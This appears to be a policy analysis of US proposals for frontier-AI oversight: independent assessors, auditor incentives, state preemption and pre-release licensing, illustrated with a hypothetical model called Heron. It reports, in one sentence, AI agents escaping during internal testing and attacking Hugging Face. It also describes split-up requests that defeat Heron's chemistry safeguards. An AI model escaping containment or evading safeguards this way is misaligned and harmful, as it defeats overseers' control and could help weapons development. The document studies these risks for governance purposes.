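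Pellworth starts with Larkfield's own test records, which include scores of 31 tasks completed without safeguards and three with them. It repeats some of those tests, adds its own attacks, and finds that split-up requests succeed on 19 tasks. It also examines how Larkfield uses Heron internally, because the bill expressly extends the assessment to internal use. If Larkfield refuses to hand over a log, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Pellworth can't enforce the penalty itself, but it can refer the refusal to the Attorney General and describe the gap in its report.

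The test results alone can't settle the benefit-risk judgment, so the report has to explain how Pellworth reached its conclusion from the results of 19 tasks. Pellworth's lead partner signs a statement that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material, and that the firm was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. The report goes to the Under Secretary and Larkfield at the same time, so Larkfield can't ask for changes before the government sees it.

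Larkfield then has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. Pellworth has seven days to say whether that is enough. By day 30, Larkfield must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes Pellworth's opinion, and must publish a redacted copy of the report.

| What comes to light | Who may act | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield withheld test records | The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in | Seek a fine and a court order |
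| The safeguards fall short, but the danger isn't imminent | Larkfield | Fix them or decline to |
| The same | The Under Secretary | Order another assessment |
| An earlier clean finding no longer holds | Pellworth | File a new report within seven days of deciding so |
| The danger is imminent | Pellworth, then the Commerce Secretary | Refer the case within 72 hours; consider an emergency order |
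| Pellworth missed a serious failure | The Under Secretary | Revoke its license |

The second row shows the scheme's weakest point. Larkfield must describe its response, but the bill doesn't make it an offense to fail the assessment or leave the problem unfixed. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix such problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

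The 72-hour limit starts only when Pellworth decides that the danger is imminent. If the split-up requests first succeeded on a Monday and Pellworth spent three weeks confirming the result before deciding, it would still have 72 hours to make the referral.

The definition of "imminent" has the opposite defect. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of disaster, so a risk can count as imminent even if the disaster is years away. Read literally, this might require Pellworth to refer almost every model that fails its assessment. A cautious IVO would probably do so, since it could lose its license for failing to refer one. The Secretary would then receive urgent referrals about ordinary weaknesses and might take longer to notice a real emergency. Defining imminence by how soon serious harm is likely would avoid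 this.

### From the June draft to the November revision

In the June draft, one licensed IVO would have checked both whether a developer followed its plan and whether the plan was adequate. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the draft says that CAISI would have licensed the IVOs and received their audit reports. The July bill separated the two checks and made many other changes.

| | June draft | July bill |
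|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | The new Under Secretary |
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Very large developers only |
| Who checks compliance | The IVO | An outside auditor who needs no license |
| Money for licensing | Part of CAISI's authorized $100 million a year, plus fees from IVOs and developers | None specified |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
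| Staff who report violations | Protected from retaliation | No protection |
| State laws displaced | Those aimed at model development, for three years | Those on three subjects, with no end date |

*Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the shorter reporting deadline and a yearly study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, of whether the assessors remain independent.

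Assessors depend on people inside the company to tell them where to look, so the lost protection for staff matters to them. Under the June draft, a Larkfield engineer who lost her job for reporting that the company had broken federal AI law could have claimed reinstatement and double back pay. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but doctored test records wouldn't necessarily count as one.

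On 19 November, Trahan issued a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to the Targeted News Service's copy of her press release. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that the changes include disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. An IVO checking such work would need access well before a model's release, because the danger would arise inside the company.

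The strength of the assessments will depend largely on three details of the final text: who assigns the assessor, whether its access is guaranteed, and whether it must recommend corrections. The July bill already requires reports to include any corrections the IVO recommends as necessary, and it penalizes developers that withhold access. But it lets developers choose their own assessor, which leads to the most serious objection to the scheme.

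### When the developer picks and pays its assessor

Suppose Pellworth has three clients, each paying $6 million a year, and expects to keep each for five years. If Larkfield has a 50% chance of switching to another IVO after a failing report, an honest failing report costs Pellworth $15 million on average. If Pellworth were caught giving a false pass, it could lose its license and all $90 million of its expected fees. Financially, Pellworth does better by being honest only if the chance of being caught is above one in six.

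Lawsuits would do little to change this calculation. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophic losses, except where willful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in property because of a false report could recover nothing from the IVO. Some immunity is reasonable, since a firm earning $18 million a year could never pay for a catastrophe and might not find an insurer. But the bill's immunity fits badly with Fathom's description of IVOs as "accountable for real-world outcomes", because an IVO would have little to fear except losing its license.

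The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluters there had to hire private auditors approved by the regulator to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

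The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two nearly equal groups. Plants in the comparison group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random 20 percent of these auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

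In the comparison group, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

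This is strong evidence against relying on a license alone, because licensed auditors produced those false reports. It is weaker evidence about random assignment in particular. The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, the size of the fee and whether anyone checked the work, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

The comparison with AI has other limits. A technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but honest IVOs can disagree about whether Heron's benefits outweigh its risks. An official would therefore find it harder to prove that an IVO had lied. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant, which gave owners a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate. Larkfield would face no comparable threat from an ordinary failing assessment.

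Assigning auditors at random is easier with hundreds of similar plants than with a handful of AI developers. An IVO might need months to learn how Larkfield's systems work, and every new assignment would expose the company's secrets to more people. But an American IVO would face far more public scrutiny than an auditor of a Gujarati dye factory. It might also have more bargaining power if Larkfield had few other IVOs to choose from.

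Congress could still copy most of the arrangement. Developers could pay into a fund at the Commerce Department. The department would then assign each developer an IVO for three years, picked at random from the qualified ones with enough free staff. Holding the drawing in public would also make it harder for an administration to send a friendly assessor to a company it favors or a hostile one to a company that has criticized it.

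Even without assignment, the July bill offers a partial substitute for Gujarat's repeat measurements. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and could write rules that have a different IVO do the work. If that raised Pellworth's chance of being caught after a false pass from 5 percent to 20 percent, the expected cost of lying would rise from $4.5 million to $18 million, above the $15 million cost of honesty. But the repeat tests should cover raw results, such as whether split-up requests work, because those are the findings a second assessor can show to be wrong.

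### Few assessors and an office with no budget

Licensing is of little use if too few people are qualified to do the assessments. If seven developers fall into the top tier and each assessment occupies ten specialists full time, the work would require 70 specialists, nearly three times as many as CAISI's present budget could employ. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work, or used to work, for the companies that make them. The independence rules will exclude some of these people, and stricter rules would leave fewer assessors.

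Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract specialized parts of an assessment, so Pellworth could hire a small firm of cleared weapons scientists, though it would remain responsible for their work. Subcontracting wouldn't increase the total number of these scientists.

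The bill's timetable makes the shortage worse. Every developer already in the top tier would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first license goes to an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". If Pellworth were still the only IVO a year later and could handle only two clients, the other five developers would be breaking the law through no fault of their own, and each could in principle owe $1 million a day. GAO would count the IVOs and assess their capacity in its yearly report, but the bill doesn't tie the deadline to those findings. Congress could let the Under Secretary phase in the requirement as capacity grows, starting with the developers whose models pose the greatest risk.

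An administration that disliked the scheme could also block it by never granting a license, because the deadline runs from the first one. A fixed starting date would prevent this, with CAISI or a national laboratory doing the assessments if no IVO was ready.

Much depends on the Under Secretary, a position the bill creates in one line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, who would need no particular qualifications and have no fixed term. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety plans, IVO licensing, and which changes to models and plans count as significant. If the public had 60 days to comment, only 120 would remain for drafting the rules, reading the comments and revising the text. During that period the office would also be hiring its first staff, and it would lack the special authority to pay experts more, which the June draft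 would have given CAISI.

Panels of outside experts could advise on granting and revoking licenses, including on technical questions such as whether an applicant's biology tests are sound. But the office's staff would still have to read every IVO report, decide which findings to recheck and defend a revocation in court. The sponsors should restore the June draft's funding and hiring powers, or give the job back to CAISI.

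### State audit laws

The July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of laws the clause targets. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside evaluation, so it overlaps most with the IVO scheme.

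The word "new" could cause litigation. If it means duties created after the federal law passes, Illinois could keep enforcing SB 315. The sponsors' summary points to the opposite reading, and so does the ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them. The sponsors could settle this by deleting "new" or listing the laws they mean to displace.

The July clause is narrower than the June draft's in one respect. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the June version would have overridden a California law requiring AI companies to disclose summaries of their training data. The July version would probably leave that law in place, because the clause covers only disclosures related to catastrophic risk. But the June preemption would have expired after three years. The July bill sets no end date, so a state that found the federal audits too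 weak might have to wait for Congress to change them.

Two California proposals from 2025 would have regulated the assessors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given a developer a defense against some lawsuits over harm. That defense would have given developers a strong reason to seek certificates, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The FRONTIER Act instead gives immunity to the assessor and leaves the developer open to claims.

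AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enroll with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. The July preemption clause might not affect AB 1405 or SB 813, because it displaces obligations on developers, while AB 1405 mainly puts duties on auditors and SB 813 makes certification optional. If California enacted something like AB 1405, Pellworth might need both a federal license and state enrollment to examine a company in San Francisco.

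Timing is a more urgent problem. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so on the dates in the Larkfield example, Illinois would lose its audit duty on 1 March 2027. The first federal compliance audit would not begin until about a year later, and the first IVO report might not arrive until September 2029. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' statements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the policy director of the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions". AVERI also says there that state laws should stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. AVERI is right, and Congress could fix the problem by delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal duty takes effect.

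Trahan's November revision goes further, because it would displace only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that her summary aims "to create a federal floor" and that the bill text was not yet out by 26 November. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject any bill that made federal standards a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would set a federal floor. Some conservatives also object to preemption. In June, Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

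A floor removes the risk that Congress will replace a good state law with a weaker federal one, but it requires someone to decide which law is stronger. Suppose a state required a yearly audit by a firm chosen by lot, while federal law required reports every six months from a firm that Larkfield chose. The state rule would make the auditor more independent, but the federal rule would require more frequent reports. Comparing the laws provision by provision would preserve both advantages, and Larkfield could comply by having a firm chosen by lot report every six months.

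Developers would still complain about the differing state laws that preemption is supposed to end. A few extra audits would cost a company of Larkfield's size little, but each one would use specialists who are already scarce. States could reduce the duplication by accepting the federal report and asking the assessor only for what their own laws add.

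## Licensing models before release

Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield could release Heron even if an outside assessor reported that the model's safeguards were too weak, unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. If the model itself needed a license, releasing Heron would be illegal until an official approved it, as with a new medicine. Few federal proposals go that far. S. 2938, for instance, requires developers to take part in tests but sets no pass mark.

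### What happens after a bad result

Suppose officials learn that Heron helps with 19 of the 40 chemistry tasks when requests are split into smaller parts. The designs for pre-release review differ most in what Larkfield could do next.

| Design | What Larkfield could do after the bad result |
|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Presumably release Heron, at some risk to its own license |
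| S. 5616 (2024) | Release Heron until an official prohibits it |
| Executive order (June 2026) | Release Heron, with no penalty under the order |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | Release Heron |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Keep Heron back if the government blocks it |
| Warner's S. 5061 (July 2026) | Release Heron 21 days after handing over the weights |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft (Sept. 2026) | Challenge a government block in federal court |
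| Warner-Schatz-Kim bill (autumn 2026) | Release Heron after sharing it, unless the bill lets officials refuse |

The 2023 framework made testing a condition of a company's license but didn't specify which results would cause the company to lose it. Larkfield could argue that it had met the condition by testing Heron, whatever the tests found. If only one of Larkfield's models had a problem, the oversight body might also hesitate to revoke a license that covered all of them.

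S. 5616, which five U.S. senators introduced in December 2024, has the most complete procedure. Developers would notify a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and send it their findings from a government-designed test limited to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The Under Secretary running the office could then spend up to 90 days reviewing the findings against a standard rubric, demand more material, and prohibit deployment if the safeguards were insufficient.

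The bill doesn't expressly require Larkfield to wait for the review. Section 9 forbids deploying a model that "has been prohibited", so Larkfield could send its notice on Monday and release Heron on Tuesday. A prohibition ten weeks later could presumably end access through Larkfield's website, but it couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded. The Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation, which might be enough to create a waiting period, but Congress should put one in the bill itself.

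The definition of a covered model has a more basic flaw. It includes only a model that "is accessible to users in the United States", so under a literal reading, Heron wouldn't be covered until after its release. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the procedure, but adding "or will be" after "is" would remove the doubt.

Knowingly deploying a prohibited model could bring up to ten years in prison, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Larkfield could request a new review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, and either would take up to 90 days. If the office used its full 90 days and took another five to notify Larkfield, an appeal filed immediately would end by day 185.

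OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a model, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. A bad result would still matter if someone later sued OpenAI, because the blueprint rejects blanket protection from liability. Khan objects that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard.

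Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime based on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. So the two best-known American developers disagreed in June about whether officials should have that power.

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed in September would have let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the main dispute was over who would run the tests. The senators had published no text, and Reuters reported that they were still discussing how much power the government would have.

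The role of the courts would determine whether a slow lawsuit hurt the government or Larkfield. Customers could use Heron during the lawsuit if the government had to win in court before blocking it, but not if the government could block it first and leave Larkfield to sue. Reuters' account suggests the second arrangement, since it describes companies challenging a decision the government has already made.

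Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have a separate bill, called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 in PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that the bill would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release. The three senators tried to force a vote on it in the autumn. The sharing requirement would give officials early access to a model, but it would amount to licensing only if they could also block the model's release.

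Warner's own bill from July is the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061). According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. For Larkfield, a full year of penalties would come to at least $36.5 million, or about 1.2 percent of its revenue. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, called Warner's package the first that would make pre-release access mandatory under federal law. S. 5616 would have required developers to submit test findings, but the office would have had to ask for anything more.

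Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, would have independent auditors verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If releasing a model without a passing audit were illegal, the auditor would in effect issue the license. Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee in January, so her framework may matter more than the stalled September draft.

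### What happened under the June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) reported that day that the order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block launches.

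Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. MeriTalk described the controls as ending foreign nationals' access, while the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that they ended all public access. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

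OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. That day, it instead released a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. It says the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the company may release it to everyone. The think tank regards what happened to Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview two weeks after seeing it happen.

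No law required OpenAI to get permission to release GPT-5.6, so the clearance wasn't strictly a license. The evidence that the government coerced OpenAI is mostly the order of events, and the company's public statement mentioned a request but no threat. OpenAI may also have agreed because it wanted the government's goodwill, or because it thought a limited preview was a sensible precaution for a model it treats as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology.

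The licensing label fits Anthropic's case better than GPT-5.6's. Export controls are a licensing system, because a company needs the Commerce Department's permission to send a controlled item abroad. For GPT-5.6, "pressure" is more accurate on the present evidence. That would change if a developer refused a similar request and the government then used export controls against it. President Trump said in September that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools, which suggests he may use them again.

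Whatever the process should be called, the Center for American Progress is right to object that nobody outside it knew what GPT-5.6 had to achieve, how long the government could take or where OpenAI could have appealed. In August, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, criticized the government's "haphazard" responses and its opaque standards for judging national security risk.

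The administration's testing framework was still secret on 13 October. Conner (2026) noted that day in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces aren't independent support for the licensing label.

The White House has since preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits. The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order places no obligations on private companies, but the order does call for a draft legal definition of the new term by late November. If Congress adopted a different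 definition, existing AI laws could cover different products.

At a meeting on 3 December, the administration and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments don't make any release depend on an official's approval, but Arnold & Porter notes that such commitments can gradually shape what courts regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

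### A workable license decision

A licensing law would have to replace this informal process with one that both sides could predict. The timetable below would let the office repeat the most important tests without keeping every model off the market for months. The periods are judgment calls, and Congress could lengthen them if the office regularly needed more time.

| Stage | Latest day | What happens |
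|---|---|---|
| Application | 0 | Larkfield submits Heron and its evidence |
| Completeness check | 7 | The office accepts the file or lists what is missing |
| Testing | 45 | Government testers repeat a sample and try their own attacks |
| Decision | 60 | The office approves, approves with conditions, or refuses |
| Technical appeal | 90 | Three experts who took no part in the decision review it |
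| Court | As soon as possible | A federal judge reviews the decision |

The application should identify the exact version of Heron and how Larkfield plans to release it. The evidence file would contain the settings of each safeguard, the strongest evidence against Larkfield's own safety claims, and every test series, including failed ones. The completeness check needs a fixed date because S. 5616 starts its 90 days only when the office accepts the developer's notice. Without one, the office could delay its deadline indefinitely by not accepting the notice.

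One criterion for approval might be 95 percent confidence that skilled attackers obtain dangerous chemistry help in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. If testers made 200 independent attempts, Heron could pass only if no more than four succeeded.

A model whose true rate was within the limit would sometimes fail this test. A model with a true rate of 1 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time, but one with a true rate of 2 percent would pass only about 63 percent. If the test used 400 attempts and allowed up to 12 successes, the model with the 2 percent rate would pass about 94 percent of the time. The extra 200 attempts would cost about $360,000, which Larkfield would probably be willing to pay to avoid being wrongly refused a license. The law should require developers to choose the number of attempts in advance.

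After Heron fails on the split-up requests, Larkfield might add a monitor that reads whole conversations, and testers might then succeed in three of 200 new attempts. Heron would now pass, but it would still have a dangerous ability behind its safeguards. Conditional approval would suit this case. Larkfield could offer Heron through its own servers, limit advanced chemistry help to approved laboratories, and report any new way around the monitor. The approval would not cover publishing the weights, and would expire after six months unless Larkfield renewed it.

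If the office refused a license, it should name the criterion Heron had failed and the evidence that would change the decision. S. 5616 handles this well by requiring the Under Secretary to explain each prohibition and give appropriate technical feedback. Its appeals process is weaker because appeals go to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee who runs the same department. A panel of outside experts could judge technical disputes more credibly, and a court could then check whether the office had followed the law.

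### When the deadline passes without a decision

If five developers each changed a model every month and needed a license for each change, they would file 60 applications a year. On its present budget, CAISI would fail to decide about 32 of them by the deadline.

If silence counts as approval, all 32 models go on sale, including one or two dangerous ones. Treating it as refusal keeps those dangerous models off the market, along with about 30 harmless ones. If each model was worth $25 million a month to its users, as Heron is, delaying 30 of them for three months would cost $2.25 billion. Testing all 32 would cost only about $11.5 million, so underfunding the office would cost far more than it saved.

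If applications are approved automatically when the office misses its deadline, developers also benefit from filing during a busy month, and the industry benefits from keeping the office's budget small. Khan similarly argued that under OpenAI's blueprint, the evaluation binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff to keep up. Officials might also refuse applications on the last day to gain time and prevent automatic approval.

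If an application counts as refused when the licensing office doesn't respond, an official can block a model without giving a reason. Larkfield may have no decision to appeal, and a president who disliked the company could stop its releases by understaffing the office.

Under a better rule, an early screening test would determine what happens if the office hasn't decided by day 60. If Heron showed no dangerous ability with its safeguards off, it would be approved automatically. If it did show one, Larkfield could release it only to approved customers and could ask a court to order a decision. The office could then spend most of its time on models that showed a dangerous ability. The screening test would still have to be good, because a model whose dangerous ability it missed would be approved automatically at the deadline.

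Money alone might not solve the problem. S. 5616 would have authorized $50 million, enough to pay 125 specialists $400,000 each, and they could run about 140 test series in a year. But the bill named no amount for later years. It would also have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the ordinary federal pay rules, which would have helped it compete with developers for staff.

### The case for a license

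The argument for licensing begins with harm that nobody can undo. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, warns that terrorists and less sophisticated attackers could misuse frontier AI to help build weapons. If people download Heron's weights and use them that way, a later order to Larkfield won't undo the harm. The laboratory trial with novices leaves the size of this danger uncertain.

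Supporters also need to show that developers would release some dangerous models if no license were required. A rival may release first if Larkfield waits, and the fear of lawsuits is a weak deterrent when a catastrophe would cause more damage than any company could pay for.

Neither point justifies a license unless officials can tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones, and this is the weakest part of the case for licensing. Khan observes that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or AI self-improvement. Tests for hacking are much better, and expert attacks on safeguards can show whether customers get dangerous help. S. 5616 sensibly limits its veto to weapons and cyber risks, although that leaves out loss of control, which now worries many people most.

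Licensing is justified only if it does something that lighter rules can't. Incident reports, audits and restricted access would probably be enough for most models. The power to block a release adds the most when a model has a proven dangerous ability, its safeguards are weak, and its developer wants to release it anyway. Congress could therefore require licenses only for models that show such an ability in screening, instead of for every model above a computing threshold.

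### Objections and replies

**Barriers to entry.** Licensing costs matter more to a small company than to a large one. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches as it tries to enter the frontier tier. The fee would be small compared with the cost of training. A test series costs $360,000, while training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million if a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Delay is more serious, and is a good reason to set a firm deadline for reviews. A startup that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell would lose about $20 million during a 60-day review.

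S. 5616 would create another barrier by requiring "any person" deploying a covered model to evaluate it. A small company that adapted someone else's licensed model for hospitals might have to repeat the evaluation. Congress could let the company rely on the original license unless it substantially modified the model.

The largest developers could capture the office, because it would need technical help and they have most of the experts. Its tests might then come to suit those developers. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is open to influence from the most technically capable company it regulates. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute gives a similar warning about the largest companies shaping federal policy, according to Biometric Update.

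President Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN. People who suspect regulatory capture would answer that these leaders expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more. That may be part of their motive, but the danger could still be real. Government-run tests, public comment on new criteria, and limits on officials taking jobs at the companies they license would reduce the risk of capture. Private auditing and voluntary standards are also vulnerable to capture, so the objection doesn't apply only to licensing.

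Anyone who downloads Heron's weights can remove its safeguards, so the office would have to judge an open-weight release by what Heron can do without them. Without safeguards, Heron can do 31 of the 40 tasks, or 36 after further training. For the most capable models, this standard could amount to a ban on publishing the weights, and researchers and small companies would then lose models they can inspect and adapt.

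One partial answer is to compare Heron with open models that people already have. If those models give equally useful help with 30 of the tasks, refusing Heron's release prevents little harm. S. 5616 would not allow this comparison if the open models are also frontier models, because its baseline is what a person could do without any frontier model. Larkfield could also offer Heron on its own servers for six months and then apply to publish the weights, when there would be more evidence of how people misused it.

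**Foreign developers.** A Chinese company could publish a similar model abroad while Larkfield waited for permission. S. 5616 would apply to any covered model accessible to American users, wherever its developer was based, but an American court would struggle to enforce an order against a company with no American staff or assets. The government could more easily stop American cloud companies from offering the model than stop people from downloading it.

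This limits how long refusing a license helps. If an equally dangerous foreign model appears nine months later, keeping Heron off the market delays the danger by at most nine months. Software companies could use that time to repair weaknesses that Heron can find, but the delay would do less to protect people against a biological weapon. The Center for American Progress thinks American developers have a clear lead, which makes the delay more valuable but also gives them more to lose from slow reviews.

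**Political favoritism.** A president who controls the licensing office could reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model while excluding the Democratic National Committee. It also points to the current administration's legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has tried to designate a supply chain risk. That dispute makes the worry reasonable, though it doesn't prove that politics drove the June export controls.

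A licensing law could make favoritism harder than it is now if it required published criteria, written reasons and prompt court review. But officials would still have their existing powers to restrict models. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and access to the courts for any restriction on a model, whichever legal authority the government uses. Without such a rule, an administration that lost a licensing case could try export controls instead.

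**Free speech.** Developers could argue that a model's weights and answers are speech, and that requiring government permission to publish them is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But programmers can exchange ideas by reading source code, while almost nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights; people just run them. The government would argue that it was regulating what Heron does, much as it regulates other dangerous products.

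*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is a useful guide to drafting a licensing law, even if model weights turn out not to be speech. The Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films and required censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and submit to prompt judicial review. By that standard, it would be hard to defend a law that let an agency block a release indefinitely by not responding. Congress should also forbid license conditions about political opinions, since the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to models' outputs.

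**Harm before release.** A release license would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing. A thief could also steal Heron's weights before Larkfield applied for a license. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies have asked Congress to require that models be examined both before companies use them internally and before they sell them.

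S. 5616 would partly meet this objection. It would require developers to follow government standards for adversarial testing during training and for protecting weights from theft, whether or not they planned a release, but it would not give officials a veto over internal use. With a veto, officials would have to judge a model while it was still changing, perhaps several times a month, and could block experiments that developers need to make the model safer. A more practical rule would require Larkfield to notify the office before giving Heron internet access or letting it run large numbers of agents, and to have outside testers check the containment first.

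## What medicines, aircraft and reactors show about approval on test evidence

Supporters of government approval for AI models often point to industries that already have it. In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said companies might have to wait to release some models until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*. In September Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal agency similar to those for nuclear energy and airplanes, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported.

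The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can all refuse to approve a product based on test results. Each regulates products that change slowly and has decades of failures to check its tests against. An office judging Larkfield's model Heron would have neither advantage.

### Medicines: three phases of trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug normally tests it on people in three phases. Phase I usually involves a few dozen people and mainly tests safety and dose. In phase II, up to a few hundred patients take the drug, and the company looks for signs that it works. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The company then sends its data to the FDA, whose staff analyze it themselves and decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for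 the proposed use.

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculated how often drugs got through each stage of development between 2014 and 2023. The data cover 10,954 programs, each pairing one drug with one disease.

| Stage | Success rate | Programs left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
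| FDA review | 91.8% | 67 |

Companies give up on 927 of the 1,000 drug programs before asking for approval, and only about six more fail at the FDA. Companies seldom apply with a drug that did badly in its trials, so the FDA's approval rate of about 92 percent doesn't mean that it is lenient. If an AI licensing office approved 92 percent of applications, the public would learn little from that figure without knowing how many models developers had held back.

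The rates are also less precise than their decimals suggest. Companies drop some drugs because they wouldn't sell well, not because of safety. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) warned in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* that earlier estimates from industry databases could suffer from selection bias.

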